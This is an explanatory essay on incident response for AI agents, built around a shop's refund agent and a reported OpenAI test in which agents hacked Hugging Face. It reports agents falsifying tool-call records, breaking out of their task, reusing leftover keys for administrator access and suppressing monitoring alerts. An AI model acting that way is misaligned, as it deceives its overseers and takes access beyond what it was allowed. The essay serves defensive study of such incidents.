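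An alert about hacking during a hacking test could easily have seemed normal on 27 June, even though the warnings look obvious now. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had proof that agents had taken over a system. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise at the time how significant the messages between agents were.

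### What a log has to contain

To reconstruct a refund, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, what it did and what it was allowed to do at that moment. For every tool call, the shop should record:

- the exact time and the complaint it belongs to
- the model version, instructions and tools in use
- the text and records the agent had received
- the inputs to the tool and its full reply
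- the credential used and the limits in force
- who approved the action, and what their screen showed.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose keeping records of design changes, safeguards and approvals. Without these records, an investigator might see that the refund limit was $200 but not who had raised it from $100.

Gaps in the records made the Hugging Face case harder to investigate. OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls, which the investigators used to check their estimates of the others. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because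 the agents' working environments had restarted.

Agents can also falsify records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no attempt it saw altered the logs its graders or monitors use, so the investigators and OpenAI may be describing different records. Either way, the shop's payment system should keep its own record of every refund in a place the agent can't write to.

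Full logs contain customers' names, addresses and photos, which makes them worth stealing. Sidhu and colleagues list this conflict between traceability and privacy as an open problem. The shop can reduce the conflict by storing the sensitive text separately, letting only a few people open it, and deleting it once customers can no longer dispute the refund.

### Missed events and false alarms

An alarm sensitive enough to catch every fault will also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose the agent pays 17 refunds an hour on average, with purely random variation, and a fault then makes it pay every refund twice. An alert based on the hourly number of payments would perform like this:

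| Alert threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault in its first full hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 payments | About one a day | 86% |
| 30 payments | About one every two weeks | 72% |
| 35 payments | Less than one a year | 44% |

Real demand rises and falls during the day, so false alarms would be more common than this. An engineer who gets one every night will soon start to ignore them.

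Checking what the agent did is better than relying on a simple count, because two payments for one kettle are wrong however busy the hour is. Iyer recommends such alerts because an agent can cause harm without producing an error message. But someone has to think of each pattern in advance, so the shop should also keep the count for faults nobody anticipated.

Automatic alerts still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring systems, reported 38.3% of incidents. At the shop, a customer who gets no refund will probably complain, though one who gets two may not. Someone therefore has to read complaints at weekends too.

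OpenAI has since chosen to accept more false alarms. Its monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The same rule would do little harm at the shop, where a half-hour pause delays eight or nine refunds. It would be a poor rule for an agent that freezes stolen bank accounts, because thieves could keep taking money during the pause.

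OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made this estimate itself and already knew what the monitors had to find.

### What delay costs

The refund agent can pay out at most $5,000 an hour. If the shop takes two hours to detect a fault and half an hour to stop the agent, it can lose 2.5 × $5,000 = $12,500. That exceeds the shop's $10,000 worst-day limit. Earlier decisions determine how long each stage takes:

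| Interval | Time | Possible loss | Earlier decision that shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fault to alert | 2 hours | $10,000 | Which actions the shop logs and which patterns trigger an alert |
| From alert to decision | 20 minutes | $1,667 | Letting the engineer on duty pause the agent without asking |
| From decision to stop | 10 minutes | $833 | Building one switch that cuts off payments, and rehearsing its use |

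The shop should work on detection first. Cutting detection time to half an hour would reduce the total loss to $5,000, while halving the time to decide and stop would save only $1,250.

Holding refunds for two hours before payment saves even more. When the agent stops after two and a half hours, staff can still cancel the refunds it requested in the last two hours, which leaves a loss of $2,500. This works only if the alert monitors requests, because the hold would also delay an alert that monitors completed payments.

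The $12,500 figure also assumes that refunds go out at a steady rate. A fault that pays one $100 refund a second would use up the hourly limit of 50 refunds in less than a minute, and again each time the limit resets. If the limit resets on the hour, a fault that runs from 12:59 to 3:29 could use four hours' allowance and cost $20,000. An alert triggered when the agent reaches its limit would catch this fault within the first minute.

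### The response, step by step

NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025) is the standard US guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. The previous edition described a cycle of four phases, from preparation to a review afterwards. Revision 3 organises the work under six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This suits agents well, because much of what shortens the shop's response is preparation.

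But the guide deals with cybersecurity, and an agent that pays the wrong customer may be using a valid credential for an action it was allowed to take. Agents add some tasks to an ordinary security response, such as halting other agents, saving the agent's memory and undoing authorised actions. The shop's plan could have ten steps:

1. **Detect the event.** Whoever receives the alert notes the time and opens a record, even if the alert looks false.
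2. **Rank its severity.** The responder asks whether harm is continuing, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the agent got past a limit. An agent that got past a limit belongs in the top category even if nobody has lost anything yet. If money is still leaving, the responder should stop the agent before ranking anything.
3. **Stop the agent.** The responder uses the switch that cuts off payments and then confirms that no more are going out.
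4. **Revoke its credentials.** A stopped agent can restart, and another agent may hold the same credential. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. The shop should therefore also replace any key that can create new credentials.
5. **Halt dependent agents.** An agent that sends replacements may be relying on false refund records. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but it found another version six days later. A complete inventory makes such gaps less likely.
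6. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, instructions, model version and memory before anyone rebuilds the system. They should also check the memory before restarting the agent, since it may bring the fault back.
7. **Reverse or compensate the actions.** Staff cancel pending refunds and pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused. Other systems may already have acted on the errors, as Iyer warns. If the stock system ordered 50 kettles because of false returns, someone has to cancel that order too.
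8. **Notify the people affected.** Exact details help. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face which credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which helped the companies see that they were investigating the same event.
9. **Investigate the cause.** This can take weeks, so it shouldn't hold up the earlier steps.
10. **Decide on the return to service.** On 7 July, OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but its agents found another within a day. The shop should restart its agent with approval for every refund, and someone other than the agent's owner should agree to the restart.

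### Finding the cause

An agent's account of its error, as in the PocketOS case, is weak evidence because the model generates it afterwards. Asking the agent is still worthwhile if investigators check the answer against records the agent can't alter, such as the payment provider's. Reasoning text from before the action is somewhat better evidence, but it can also be misleading.

AI analysis of other agents' records has similar problems. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and in another case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators can't rule out that it lied to them, but they say they could not have finished in time without it. The shop could avoid this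 problem in most incidents by having people read the records, since two people can read an hour's worth of refunds in an afternoon.

Outside investigators can be more credible than the company itself, but their credibility depends on the terms they work under. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

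Their report is good evidence of what the agents did. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 joined the attack. But the report did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes, so the public has only the company's account of why staff let the tests continue. Other organisations could probably learn more from that decision than from the details of the attack. METR has since called for investigators to have much wider access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

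The two reports also differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. This affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions wouldn't stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. Both reports say impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The shop can apply this by not counting an escalated complaint as a failure.

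### A framework for causes, and what is still missing

As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as the model's training data and learning methods; contextual factors, such as the agent's tools and any hidden instructions it reads; and cognitive errors, such as misinterpreting a request. The paper also specifies which logs and system information an investigator needs to tell these causes apart.

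Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer twice for the same kettle. Its training may have favoured closing cases quickly (a system factor), the payment system may have been slow to confirm the first refund (a contextual factor), and the agent may have treated the delay as a failure (a cognitive error). Listing all three discourages investigators from stopping at "the AI made a mistake". The list doesn't show which factor mattered most, but the shop could test that by replaying the case with only one factor changed, as in a matched replication.

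The framework fits the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and the impossible tasks and shared package service were part of the context. The cognitive category is harder to apply because the agents hadn't simply misunderstood the request. Their reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

Sidhu and colleagues identify wider gaps. There is no standard way to rank the severity of AI incidents, and no widely used system for collecting near misses. Reporting forms ask for different information, and even an "end date" could mean the day the harm stopped or the day someone fixed the system. The researchers propose a form that asks reporters to mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. These labels would also be useful in the shop's internal reports, because people otherwise tend to treat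 early guesses as facts.

### Who has to report what

In the EU, reporting duties depend on a company's role and the kind of system. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The position in December 2026 is:

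| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Serious incidents | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
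| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Serious incidents and possible corrections | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Bank or other financial firm (DORA) | Major technology incidents | Its financial regulator | First notice usually within 24 hours | Since January 2025 |

The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its original date still stands. But the postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so in practice providers probably won't have to report much under Article 73 before December 2027.

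Some reporting duties overlap. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a financial firm already reporting under DORA would have to report an incident again under the AI Act only if it affected fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions.

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act wouldn't require the shop to report wrong refunds. But if the agent leaked customers' addresses, the shop would normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours under EU data protection law. Reporting near misses and smaller losses is mostly voluntary.

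California has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026, usually within 15 days. The Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the law mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not if this happens during a test designed to produce that behaviour. Developers send the required reports to the state, not the public.

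OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in publicly. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar events remain undisclosed.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that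 the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

The case is at an early stage, so these are still allegations. But companies can already see that their disclosures can be used against them, because Bonta cites problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, including agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. Companies might respond by publishing less. Mandatory reporting would weaken that incentive, since a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

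### Turning findings into changes

Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself. In early July, for example, OpenAI's staff first responded by removing a shared credential and blocking the vulnerable parts of the package service. But the agents were still trying to get around their restrictions, and they soon found another way out.

There is little data on how often reviews fail to change anything, but the likely reasons are familiar. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions is quicker than rebuilding a payment tool. The necessary change may belong to a department that wasn't at the review, or to a vendor whose contract has another year to run. Once the agent is working again, the people who could make the change also have more urgent things to do. The shop can reduce these problems by giving every finding an owner, a deadline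 and a test:

| Finding | Change | Test that closes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid twice after a slow confirmation | Permissions: the payment system rejects a second refund for the same item | An engineer sends the same request twice, and the system pays only once |
| The employee on duty didn't know how to stop the agent | Training: everyone on the night rota practises using the switch | In an unannounced drill, the employee stops payments within 15 minutes |
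| The vendor's log left out the tools' replies | Contract: the shop asks for full logs at renewal, and records the replies itself until then | A colleague reconstructs a randomly chosen refund from the logs |

Someone other than the person who made the change should run the test. If a finding is still unresolved after its deadline, the head of risk should be able to lower the agent's refund limit until the change is in place. The head of customer service then has a reason to finish the work, because a lower limit sends more refunds back to staff.
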